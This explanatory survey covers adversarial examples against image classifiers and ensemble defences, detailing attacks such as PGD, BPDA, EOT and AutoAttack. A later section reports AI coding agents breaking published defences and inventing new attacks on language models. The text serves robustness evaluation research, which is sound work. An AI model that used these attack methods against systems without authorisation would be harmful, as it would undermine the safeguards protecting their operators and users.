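# Ensembles and multi-scale averaging as defences against adversarial examples

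## Adversarial examples and the ways of combining predictions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph, and the model mislabels the altered version even though people see no difference from the original. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described the effect in deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and they produced such an image from every sample they tried.

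Many proposed defences against adversarial examples combine the outputs of several predictors instead of relying on one. Such a classifier is called an ensemble, and the predictors are its members. The members may be separate networks, layers of a single network, or one network applied to the same image at several sizes. Researchers hope that a change too small for people to notice cannot fool most of the members at once. Attackers who knew the designs have broken many of these defences, but some forms of averaging do hold up.

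### Definitions and the attacker's limits

Let f be a classifier and x an image with the correct label y. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example if

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of that change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 but are usually rescaled to the range 0 to 1, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 8 levels at once. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and using the full budget on all of them gives a change of L2 length 1.74. The common L2 budget of 0.5 is much smaller.

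Real attackers do not have to stay within either limit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concede that norm budgets match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect of such small changes to neural networks behaving much like linear models, an explanation that also matters for ensembles. A linear model scores an image by multiplying each of its n values by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker who moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with n even when ε stays fixed, so thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large one. Random noise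 does much less harm because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. The same network got none right when the digits had much fainter adversarial changes made for it.

Most defences in this literature are claimed to withstand white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's design, its weights and the defence. Carlini and colleagues justify this assumption with Kerckhoffs' principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defender may still keep a small, replaceable secret, such as new random numbers drawn for each prediction.

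### Why a measured robustness is only an upper bound

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32 by 32 pixel colour images. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images spread over 100 classes, which leaves only 500 training images per class and makes it much harder to classify.

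Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly for every possible x′ within the budget. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes checking this exactly as computationally intractable in general. Researchers therefore run an attack and measure the share of images that the model still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because the attack may have missed adversarial examples within the budget that a better attack would find.

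Random testing helps even less. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails once in a billion trials, and an attacker needs only one failure.

A model's measured robustness can differ greatly from its true robustness. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that became the common benchmark. It tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 published defences, and in almost every case AutoAttack gave a better estimate than the original evaluation, usually a lower one. One frequent cause of the difference is gradient masking, where a model's gradients fail to guide the attack to adversarial examples that exist. Lower bounds on robustness require a mathematical proof, as in randomised smoothing,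 and *RobustBench* (2020) notes that these bounds are often far below a model's real robustness.

An ordinary undefended network on the 2020 leaderboard of RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, has 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.00% robust accuracy at 8/255.

### What can be combined, and by what rule

The obvious members of an ensemble are separate networks, trained from different random starting points or on different data. Other sources of members take less computation, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) combine several of them in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They use checkpoints, which are copies of one network's weights saved at different moments of its training. They also attach a small linear classifier to each intermediate layer of a network, so that every layer produces its own prediction; this type of ensemble is called a self-ensemble. Finally, they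 shrink each image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels across and stack these versions with the original as a single input. Other defences transform the image in several ways, classify each copy separately and combine the results.

The aggregation rule combines the members' outputs into one answer. Each network gives every class a raw score, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. A defender can average the logits or the probabilities, count each member's top choice as a vote, take the median score for each class, or use the answer of one randomly chosen member.

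The choice of how to combine predictions matters once an attack begins. Suppose three networks classify a photograph of a cat. Two of them give "cat" a logit of 2 and "dog" a logit of 0, but an attacker has driven the third to 0 for cat and 9 for dog. In a second case, the two unattacked networks give cat a logit only 0.4 higher than dog.

| Rule | Honest members lean by 2 | Honest members lean by 0.4 |
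|---|---|---|
| Mean of logits | dog (3.00 against 1.33) | dog (3.00 against 0.27) |
| Mean of probabilities | cat (0.59 against 0.41) | dog (0.60 against 0.40) |
| Majority vote | cat (2 votes to 1) | cat (2 votes to 1) |
| Median of logits | cat (2 against 0) | cat (0.4 against 0) |
| One member at random | cat, two times in three | cat, two times in three |

Logits have no upper bound, so one badly fooled member can outweigh all the others when an ensemble averages logits. Fort and Lakshminarayanan call this a single point of failure. Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so averaging them instead limits the damage but does not eliminate it. *StableTTA* (2026) reports similar disagreement between combination rules without any attack, mostly when the members' logits are far apart.

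*CEAR* (2026) uses a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the members' probability vectors, to keep the ensemble near its majority when a few networks go wrong. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) combines two rules by drawing several members at random for each prediction and summing their probabilities. Votes and medians guard well against one faulty member, but an attacker who can push most members far enough in the same direction defeats every rule in the table.

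### The case for expecting separate mistakes

One argument for ensembles is a theorem in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026). It states that if more than half of an odd number of models each keep the right answer for every change within the budget, then so does their majority vote, because those models outvote the rest on any altered input. The proof is sound, but it requires that most of the models already be robust on that input. Ordinary networks are not, so the theorem does not help anyone build a robust ensemble from fragile networks.

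The protection a majority vote gives depends on its members failing independently on an adversarial input. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) shows that if they do, and each fails less than half the time, the chance that the vote fails drops exponentially with the number of members. For example, if an altered image fools each member with probability 30%, a vote of three fails 21.6% of the time, a vote of eleven 7.8% and a vote of twenty-one 2.6%.

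The calculation applies to an attacker who makes an image against one model and then tries it on the others. It applies poorly to a white-box attacker, who sees all twenty-one members and can search the permitted changes for one that fools eleven of them. A 2.6% chance per image does little to stop someone who can make thousands of attempts, and a search guided by gradients does far better than unguided attempts. The assumption that the members are fooled independently is also doubtful.

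### Shared mistakes

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one model also fools another. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by splitting the 60,000 training images into two halves and training networks on each. They then made adversarial examples against one network and tested the others on them. A network of a different shape, trained on the same half, misclassified 26.2% of them. A network of the same shape, trained on the other half, misclassified 5.9%, against roughly 2% on clean digits. Larger changes to the images raised the two error rates to 98% and 43%, while random noise of the same strength caused an error rate under 3%.

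Goodfellow and colleagues use the linear picture to explain why adversarial examples transfer between models. Networks that learn the same task arrive at similar weights, so a perturbation that fools one tends to fool another. The group also tested the hypothesis that each model has its own quirks, which averaging should remove. They trained twelve networks on MNIST that differed only in their random seeds. A one-step attack on the whole ensemble, which could change each pixel value by up to a quarter of its range, produced an error rate of 91.1%. The same attack on a single network of this type had produced 89.4%, so the eleven extra members gave no protection. An attack computed from only one member still made the ensemble misclassify 87.9% of the examples.

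A budget that large is generous, and twelve networks with the same design and training data are about as similar as ensemble members can be. Transfer between less similar models depends on what they share. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) finds that shared network design, pretraining and training data are each associated with stronger transfer, and that their relative importance depends on the attack. It also cautions that low transfer may only reflect a poor match between two models, and is weak evidence of the target's robustness.

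### The ensemble as a single target

Even when its members have little in common, an ensemble is still a single function from images to classes, and an attacker can optimise against that function. This is straightforward when the ensemble averages its members' logits, because the gradient of the average is the average of the members' gradients, so each step of the attack works against the members jointly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, recommend attacking the full defence this way whenever it is differentiable end to end. Votes and random draws make the gradients harder to use, but attackers can work around this.

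Whether diversity among members helps against such an attacker depends on which norm limits the perturbation, as a simple linear case shows. In an ensemble of K linear models, let each member have weights of equal total absolute size and favour the right class by the same margin. Their average is also a linear model, and an L∞ attacker can reduce its margin by ε times the sum of the absolute averaged weights. Averaging does not lower this sum if the members are identical, or if each relies on different pixels, because the attacker can change every pixel by the full ε. It lowers the sum only where members give the same pixel weights of opposite sign, so that the weights cancel. Under an L2 limit, changes to different pixels count towards a shared total, so averaging members that use separate pixels cuts the loss of margin by a factor of √K, about 3.2 for ten members, if their weight vectors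 have equal L2 length.

Real networks are not linear, but a test by Fort and Lakshminarayanan agrees with the low end of this estimate. They fine-tuned ten copies of ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, starting from the same pretrained weights. Under two of AutoAttack's attacks, the plain mean and the plain median were both more accurate than a single network at every attack strength, though at 8/255 both had an accuracy of about 0%.

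### Adversarial training as the yardstick

The defence against which to judge all this is adversarial training, which teaches a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

θ stands for the model's weights, δ for the attacker's change, L for the loss (a measure of how wrong the model is) and E for the average over the data. The inner part is an attack that searches for the most damaging change to each training image. The outer part adjusts the weights so that even this worst case does little harm. In practice, training alternates between the two, and the repeated attacks require a lot of computation.

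Their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy under their strongest attack. RobustBench later measured 44.04%, a small drop compared with some defences on the same leaderboard, which ended up near zero. Robust accuracy has risen steadily since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys 98 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench at a perturbation budget of 8/255. The best has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, the figure to beat for any ensemble that claims robustness at this budget.

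Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, which is much of the reason people keep looking for alternatives. In Bunzel's comparison, the robust models trail ordinary models of the same or a similar design by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. The robust model closest to the best undefended CIFAR-10 model is MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one and trails by 4.3 points.

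Building an ensemble entirely from adversarially trained models gives each member some robustness of its own, but the members also have similar weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that adversarially trained classifiers become sensitive in the same regions of an image, even when their designs differ, and that a plain attack on one transfers to the others about as well as an attack built for transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), using 36 network designs, reports that adversarial examples made on adversarially trained models transfer much better than those made on ordinary ones.

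## How a defence is attacked and tested

Training a network follows gradients to change its weights and lower its loss on given images. Most attacks on image classifiers also follow gradients, but they keep the weights fixed and change the image to raise the loss. Many defences have scored well only because their gradients didn't help the attack find adversarial examples, so researchers had to develop attacks that work despite such gradients and ways to check whether an attack is strong enough for its results to be trusted.

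### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues also use to produce examples for adversarial training. It starts at a random point x₀ within the budget around the original image x and repeats the update

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y))).

L is usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives the correct class. This loss is close to zero while the model is confident and right, and it rises without limit as p_y falls. Under an L∞ budget, one round of the attack has four steps:

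1. Run the current image through the model and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards through the network to get the gradient ∇L, which gives the rate at which the loss would change with each pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters, because the budget lets every value change by the full amount.
4. Apply Proj, which clips any value that has moved further than ε from the original.

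Suppose a pixel has value 100, the budget is 8 levels, the step is 2 levels and there is no random start. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and stays there because Proj clips 110 back to 108. If the sign changes later, the value comes down again. Under an L2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, and Proj shrinks the whole change whenever its length exceeds ε.

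Goodfellow and colleagues attacked their twelve networks with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single gradient step. PGD is normally stronger because it recomputes the gradient as the image changes. An attacker can also aim for one particular wrong class, and Tramèr and colleagues find that this sometimes makes the search easier, even though the goal is stricter.

### Gradient masking

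PGD fails when the gradient does not point towards adversarial examples, whether or not any exist. Simply multiplying all of a model's logits by 1,000 can have this effect. Every prediction stays the same, but the softmax now gives the top class a probability that the computer rounds to 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

(p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

where z stands for the logits and the sum runs over the wrong classes. With p_y at 1 and every other probability at 0, it vanishes. Croce and Hein, who introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues in nearly this state. Its gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and PGD achieved very little. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make the same attack far more effective.

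The most influential study of the problem is by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They use "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from the way a defence is built, and they distinguish three kinds:

- Shattered gradients do not exist or are wrong, because the defence includes a step such as rounding that has no useful derivative, or because the arithmetic is unstable.
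- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defence alters the image or the network at random. The gradient from a single run is then a poor guide to the model's usual behaviour.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long loop of computation before it classifies the image. The gradient is a product over all the stages, and a factor of 0.5 at each of 100 stages shrinks it to about 10⁻³⁰.

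The group examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks, but without proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's creators had set. The six include two that kept 5% and 9% accuracy, one of which was a method for detecting adversarial examples that its creators had not meant as a defence. The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' model kept 47% accuracy at a budget of about 8/255, and a variant called cascade adversarial training kept 15% at half that budget.

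### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a reader suspect masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one, which suggests that the iterative attack is getting stuck.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than one that uses them, although the second attacker knows strictly more.
- Some images survive an attack with no limit on the change. With an unlimited budget, any classifier should fall to 0%.
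- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, turns up adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.
- A much larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

One of the nine defences had already shown such a sign in its creators' own tests, where it kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples transferred from another model.

Simple arithmetic can also expose a bad evaluation. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, discusses a defence claimed to be over 60% accurate on MNIST digits when the attacker may change every pixel by half its range. An attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and with ten kinds of digit, no model can then be more than about 10% accurate. The same defence had a reported accuracy of 83% without an attack and 94% under attack,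 which means the attack was less effective than leaving the images unchanged.

The absence of these signs is only weak evidence that a defence does not mask its gradients. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers came to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, although some masked models show none of them. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might not cover every case.

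### Recovering a usable gradient

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with steps that have no useful derivative. Suppose a defence first cleans the image with a function g and then classifies the result with a network f. JPEG compression is a typical g: it rounds numbers, so its derivative is useless, but its output looks much like its input. Because g(x) ≈ x, the attacker can treat the derivative of g as 1 and use

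∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the cleaned image g(x).

The attack runs the full defence on the forward pass and skips the cleaning step only on the backward pass. More generally, the attacker can replace any layer that is hard to differentiate with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Athalye and colleagues found that the replacement should be used only on the backward pass, because using it on both passes made their attacks much weaker or useless. The gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more steps.

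Their attack on thermometer encoding shows how much this can matter. That defence turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The row changes in jumps, so it has no useful slope. Against an attack designed for such inputs, the defence had a reported accuracy of 50% on CIFAR-10, or 80% with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0% without adversarial training and 30% with it. Adversarial training alone gives 47%, so adding the encoding made the model less robust. The model had been trained on examples from an attack too weak to improve its robustness much.

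BPDA also works against defences that run long loops. PixelDefend, another of the nine, uses a generative model to move each image towards more typical ones before classifying it. Its creators thought that attacking the whole system was impractical because the gradients would vanish and take too much computation. BPDA doesn't differentiate the loop, and it cut accuracy from the claimed 46% to 9%. Another way around a loop is to search only among images that it would leave unchanged. The attacker writes x = h(z), with h chosen so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and optimises z instead of x. Athalye and colleagues used this idea to show that such adversarial examples exist for Defense-GAN, which replaces a handwritten digit with the closest one its generative model can produce. In practice the defence finds the closest digit only approximately, and that error made the examples fail. A second attack, with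 BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images, so Defense-GAN was the one defence among the seven that was only partially broken.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. If a defence applies a random transformation t before classifying, the attacker optimises the average result over all the transformations it might draw:

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇f(tⱼ(x)), for n random draws t₁, …, tₙ.

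The noise in this estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and a few draws per step are often enough. Athalye and colleagues needed ten draws for a defence that switches off units of the network at random. They also attacked a defence that resizes and pads each image at random, whose creators had called an attack over many random choices computationally impossible. EOT reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, even when an attack had to fool the model ten times out of ten to count as successful.

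Attacking an ensemble may require either technique, depending on how the ensemble combines its members. A small change to a pixel rarely changes a majority vote, so the vote's gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can keep the vote on the forward pass and use the mean of the members' probabilities on the backward pass. A median has a gradient, but for each class it comes only from the member with the middle value. A step against that member may only make another member the median, while the gradient of the mean takes every member into account. If the ensemble picks one member at random, a single gradient comes from only that member, so the attacker can use EOT to average over the possible choices. With only a few members, the attacker can compute this average exactly.

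BPDA can itself mask gradients if it is applied to a step that does not need it. The 2024 defence with the impossible MNIST figures appeared robust because its evaluation did this. Carlini removed the unneeded BPDA by changing one line of code, and accuracy fell to 0%. The defence's creators then added a component that rounds numbers, but did not use BPDA for it in the evaluation. Adding BPDA there broke the defence again, and a one-line change also broke a third version.

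*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), a much more recent paper, found the same difference between attackers who know a defence and attackers who do not. It tested defences for AI agents that view pages as images. When the attacker was unaware of the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. When the attacker knew the defence, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop is far larger than the margin of error.

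### AutoAttack

Even without masking, PGD depends on settings that people often choose badly. Croce and Hein found that its loss stops improving after a few steps for most step sizes, so running more steps does not necessarily make the attack stronger. They tried to remove the need for tuning with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as robust only if all four fail.

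Two of them are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size. APGD starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at fixed points. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far. One version uses the cross-entropy loss. The other uses a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

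DLR = −(z_y − the highest wrong logit) / (the highest logit − the third-highest logit).

Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 leaves this ratio unchanged, so large logits cannot hide the gradient. AutoAttack uses a form of the ratio that targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

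The results on four CIFAR-10 models, at a budget of about 8/255, show why one attack is not enough to test a defence. The figures are percentages of test images still classified correctly. Xiao and colleagues' k-winners-take-all network keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to an image make the network's predictions change abruptly.

| Model | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
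|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| k-winners-take-all (Xiao and colleagues) | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

The three attacks that use gradients give results within half a point of each other on the adversarially trained model. Each of the other models can look robust or defenceless depending on the attack. The k-winners-take-all network shows a classic warning sign, because the attack without gradients beats every attack that uses them. Its published robust accuracy was 52.4%. Across 49 models without random parts, AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 points in eight.

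For randomised models, AutoAttack includes a form of EOT. APGD averages 20 gradients at each step, and Square Attack keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs. This version leaves out FAB, because FAB's images lie so close to the border between two classes that a little randomness makes them fail. It lowered the reported accuracy of seven of nine randomised models by more than 10 points.

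AutoAttack is still not an adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker designs after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of it and limited only by the stated budget. The attacks in AutoAttack were fixed in advance, so they do not replace a vote with a smooth stand-in or single out the weakest part of a system. If the defence gives useless gradients, Square Attack is the main safeguard, and on the adversarially trained model it was almost 9 points weaker than the others. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences.

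### Testing the attack

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) propose checking whether an attack is too weak by planting an adversarial example in the model and seeing whether the attack finds it. Programmers would call this a unit test, which checks one component on a case with a known answer.

Most networks consist of many layers that extract features from the image, followed by one linear layer that turns the features into class scores. The test keeps the feature layers, where the defence usually lies, and replaces the last one. For each test image, the researcher:

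1. draws random images well inside the budget and labels them, along with the original, as class 0;
2. draws one or more random images at the very edge of the budget and labels them as class 1;
3. passes all of these through the feature layers and trains a new linear layer to separate the two classes perfectly;
4. runs the original attack on the new two-class model, starting from the original image.

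The images at the edge are adversarial examples by construction, so a sound attack should nearly always find one. The group requires an attack to succeed on 95% of images to pass. They also run a purely random search with about as many tries as the attack had. If the random search does nearly as well, the planted examples were too easy to find, and passing the test is little evidence that the attack is sound. For a defence that combines several last layers, they train several new ones and combine them in the same way.

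They applied the test to thirteen published defences, and the original attacks on eleven of them failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of the eleven, and the group broke the other two by repairing the original attacks. One was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues with a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. Its original attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time, because a software error let the model's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing the error and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 gave a perfect test score and reduced the defence's robust accuracy to 1% or less. The other was a detector of adversarial examples whose original attack had ignored the detector. The repaired attack reduced the detector's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

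Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but its users had directed it away from the label the model predicted instead of the correct label, so on images the model already got wrong, it could correct the mistake. The test cannot catch this error because its two-class model always starts with the right answer. In the other, the test was too easy, since random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. Four of the later attacks failed the test although they had broken their targets, which suggests that even the lower figures they produced were too high. An evaluation must therefore pass the test to be trusted, but passing does not prove that the defence works.

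### Fitting the attack to the defence

Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of people proposing defences who tried an adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by the time of their 2020 study. They examined thirteen recent defences from the main machine-learning conferences, several of them ensembles, and circumvented every one. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how often defences fail in general, but it does show that trying an adaptive attack doesn't guarantee a good evaluation. They needed no new tools to circumvent the defences. A common mistake in the original evaluations was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

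They first read the defence's paper and code to find out why it might fail. They then write a loss that gradient descent could plausibly optimise, choose an algorithm to optimise it, and revise both based on what goes wrong. In every case, their final attack was simpler than the one the defence's creators had used. A simple attack is easier to fix because its user can see why it failed.

Several pieces of advice recur across the thirteen cases, including that an attack on the whole defence should cover any step that processes the image first, and should avoid extra loss terms unless it needs them. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) shows why extra terms are hard to weight. It defends CLIP, a model that matches images with text, partly by detecting suspicious inputs, so the attack adds a penalty for setting off the detector. A small penalty reduced the defence's accuracy from 39.6% to 27.2%, but a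 penalty ten times as large left it at 34.7%, because too much of the attack's optimisation then went into evading the detector.

When a complicated defence depends on one or two components, attacking only those can work better than attacking the whole defence. Tramèr and colleagues looked for such components first, because defeating them often defeats the whole defence.

The loss must also be consistent, meaning that a higher loss always corresponds to a more successful attack. Otherwise even a perfect optimiser can choose an image that fails when another would succeed, and this can easily happen with ensembles. Suppose three networks vote between two classes, and the attacker maximises their average cross-entropy loss. One altered image lowers the first network's probability for the correct class to 0.0001 and leaves the other two at 0.9. The average loss is 3.14, but the ensemble still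 votes two to one for the correct class. Another image lowers two networks to 0.4 and leaves the third at 0.9. The average loss is only 0.65, but the ensemble now votes for the wrong class. Maximising the average loss would therefore select the first image over the second. A loss that stops increasing for each network once that network is fooled avoids this mistake.

An attack with a good loss can still fail if its optimiser is unsuitable or runs for too little time. Before treating a failure as evidence of robustness, the attacker should check that the loss has stopped rising. If it stopped early, the attacker should try other algorithms, including gradient-free ones. Athalye and colleagues ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. They reject limits on the attacker's computation because making an attack ten times slower does not make a model more robust.

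Tramèr and colleagues' last piece of advice concerns defences that add adversarial training, many of which they found less robust than adversarial training alone. As with thermometer encoding, the reason is that a model trained against a weak attack learns to resist only weak attacks. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) still describes progress on small perturbations as slow and often held back by evaluations that lack rigour.

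### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. Their claim concerns the decisions around the search for a perturbation, such as which loss to use, which part of the defence to attack and what to put in place of a broken gradient. The search itself is already automatic. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) observes that algorithms that need little compute, such as PGD, break image defences far more reliably than any human could, whereas in most of computer security finding new attacks still depends on human ingenuity.

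Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated some of these decisions. Their tool first looks for a version of the model that is easier to attack, by trying BPDA at every point where it can be applied and by trying to remove layers. It then searches through combinations of attack algorithms, losses and settings on a small set of images, keeps the best quarter, and tests these on more images. An attack counts as successful only if it fools the original model. On ten of 24 defences, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or slightly better. It can only recombine techniques that people have put into it, and the group thought that inventing new attacks could not yet be automated.

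AI agents that read and write code are a harder test of the claim. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how many published image defences such agents can break unaided. Its March 2025 version contains 51 implementations of real defences, from 46 papers whose code still ran, and 24 simplified ones from a course on evaluating robustness. The agent receives the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images. It breaks a defence if accuracy on the altered images is less than half of the clean accuracy. This standard is lenient to the attacker, since a defence that falls from 90% to 40% counts as broken but can still be as robust as some adversarially trained models.

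The agent works in four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and made 22 of those differentiable. A one-step attack then worked on 13, and PGD on 11. Old software was a large obstacle. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacks. The agent also struggled with masked gradients. When a gradient existed but did not help the attack, it never found the right fix, which is the part of the work that Tramèr and colleagues thought needed a person.

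Scores rose within months. The ICML version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best combination of agents broke 87% of the simplified defences and 37% of the real ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% and 13%. Because the two Claude models were almost equal on the simplified defences, results on those are a poor measure of an agent's ability to deal with real research code.

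These results contradict the claim in its strict form. Agents adapted attacks to more than a third of the real defences without a person tuning each one, although people had designed the four stages. Some of the defences had published breaks that the models might have seen in training, but giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not help it much. The claim does hold for a fixed procedure such as AutoAttack. All these agents run on models from 2025 or earlier, so 37% understates what current ones can do. Inventing new attacks no longer looks out of reach either. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents with access to more than 30 existing methods devised new white-box attacks on language models that outperformed those methods. *Claudini* proposes such automated attacks as the minimum standard for testing any defence.

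## Three combined defences tested in 2017

By 2017 researchers had proposed many defences that each stopped some attacks, and combining them was an obvious next step. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences make a strong one. They attacked two defences whose creators had chosen components to compensate for each other's weaknesses, and a third that they built themselves from unrelated detectors. All three can refuse to classify an image, so an attacker must cause a wrong label without triggering a refusal. The creators of the first two had tested them only against attackers who did not know about the defence.

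### Searching for the smallest change

He and colleagues did not set a perturbation budget. They used an attack that looks for the closest adversarial example, however far away that turns out to be. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, had used the same attack to get past ten detectors. For a target class t, it minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · J(x′), where J = max( highest other logit − z_t, −κ ).

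The first term is the square of the distortion, which is the L2 length of the change. J falls as the target class's lead over the other classes grows, until that lead reaches κ. The attacker finds the constant c by trial, because too small a value leaves the image's label unchanged and too large a value changes the image more than necessary. The attacker rewrites J to attack a particular defence, and the defence has helped if the average distortion goes up.

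### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, start from the idea that images contain more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers can exploit the excess. Their detector removes detail in two ways. Colour reduction rounds each pixel value to one of 2ᵇ evenly spaced levels, which removes small changes to many pixels. With b = 1, every pixel of a handwritten digit becomes black or white. Smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes large changes to a few pixels.

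The network classifies the original image and both squeezed versions, giving three lists of class probabilities. The detector computes the L1 distance between each pair of lists, which is the sum of the absolute differences and ranges from 0 to 2. If the largest distance exceeds a threshold, the detector rejects the image. Most ensembles use voting to override a fooled member, but this one uses disagreement as evidence of an attack.

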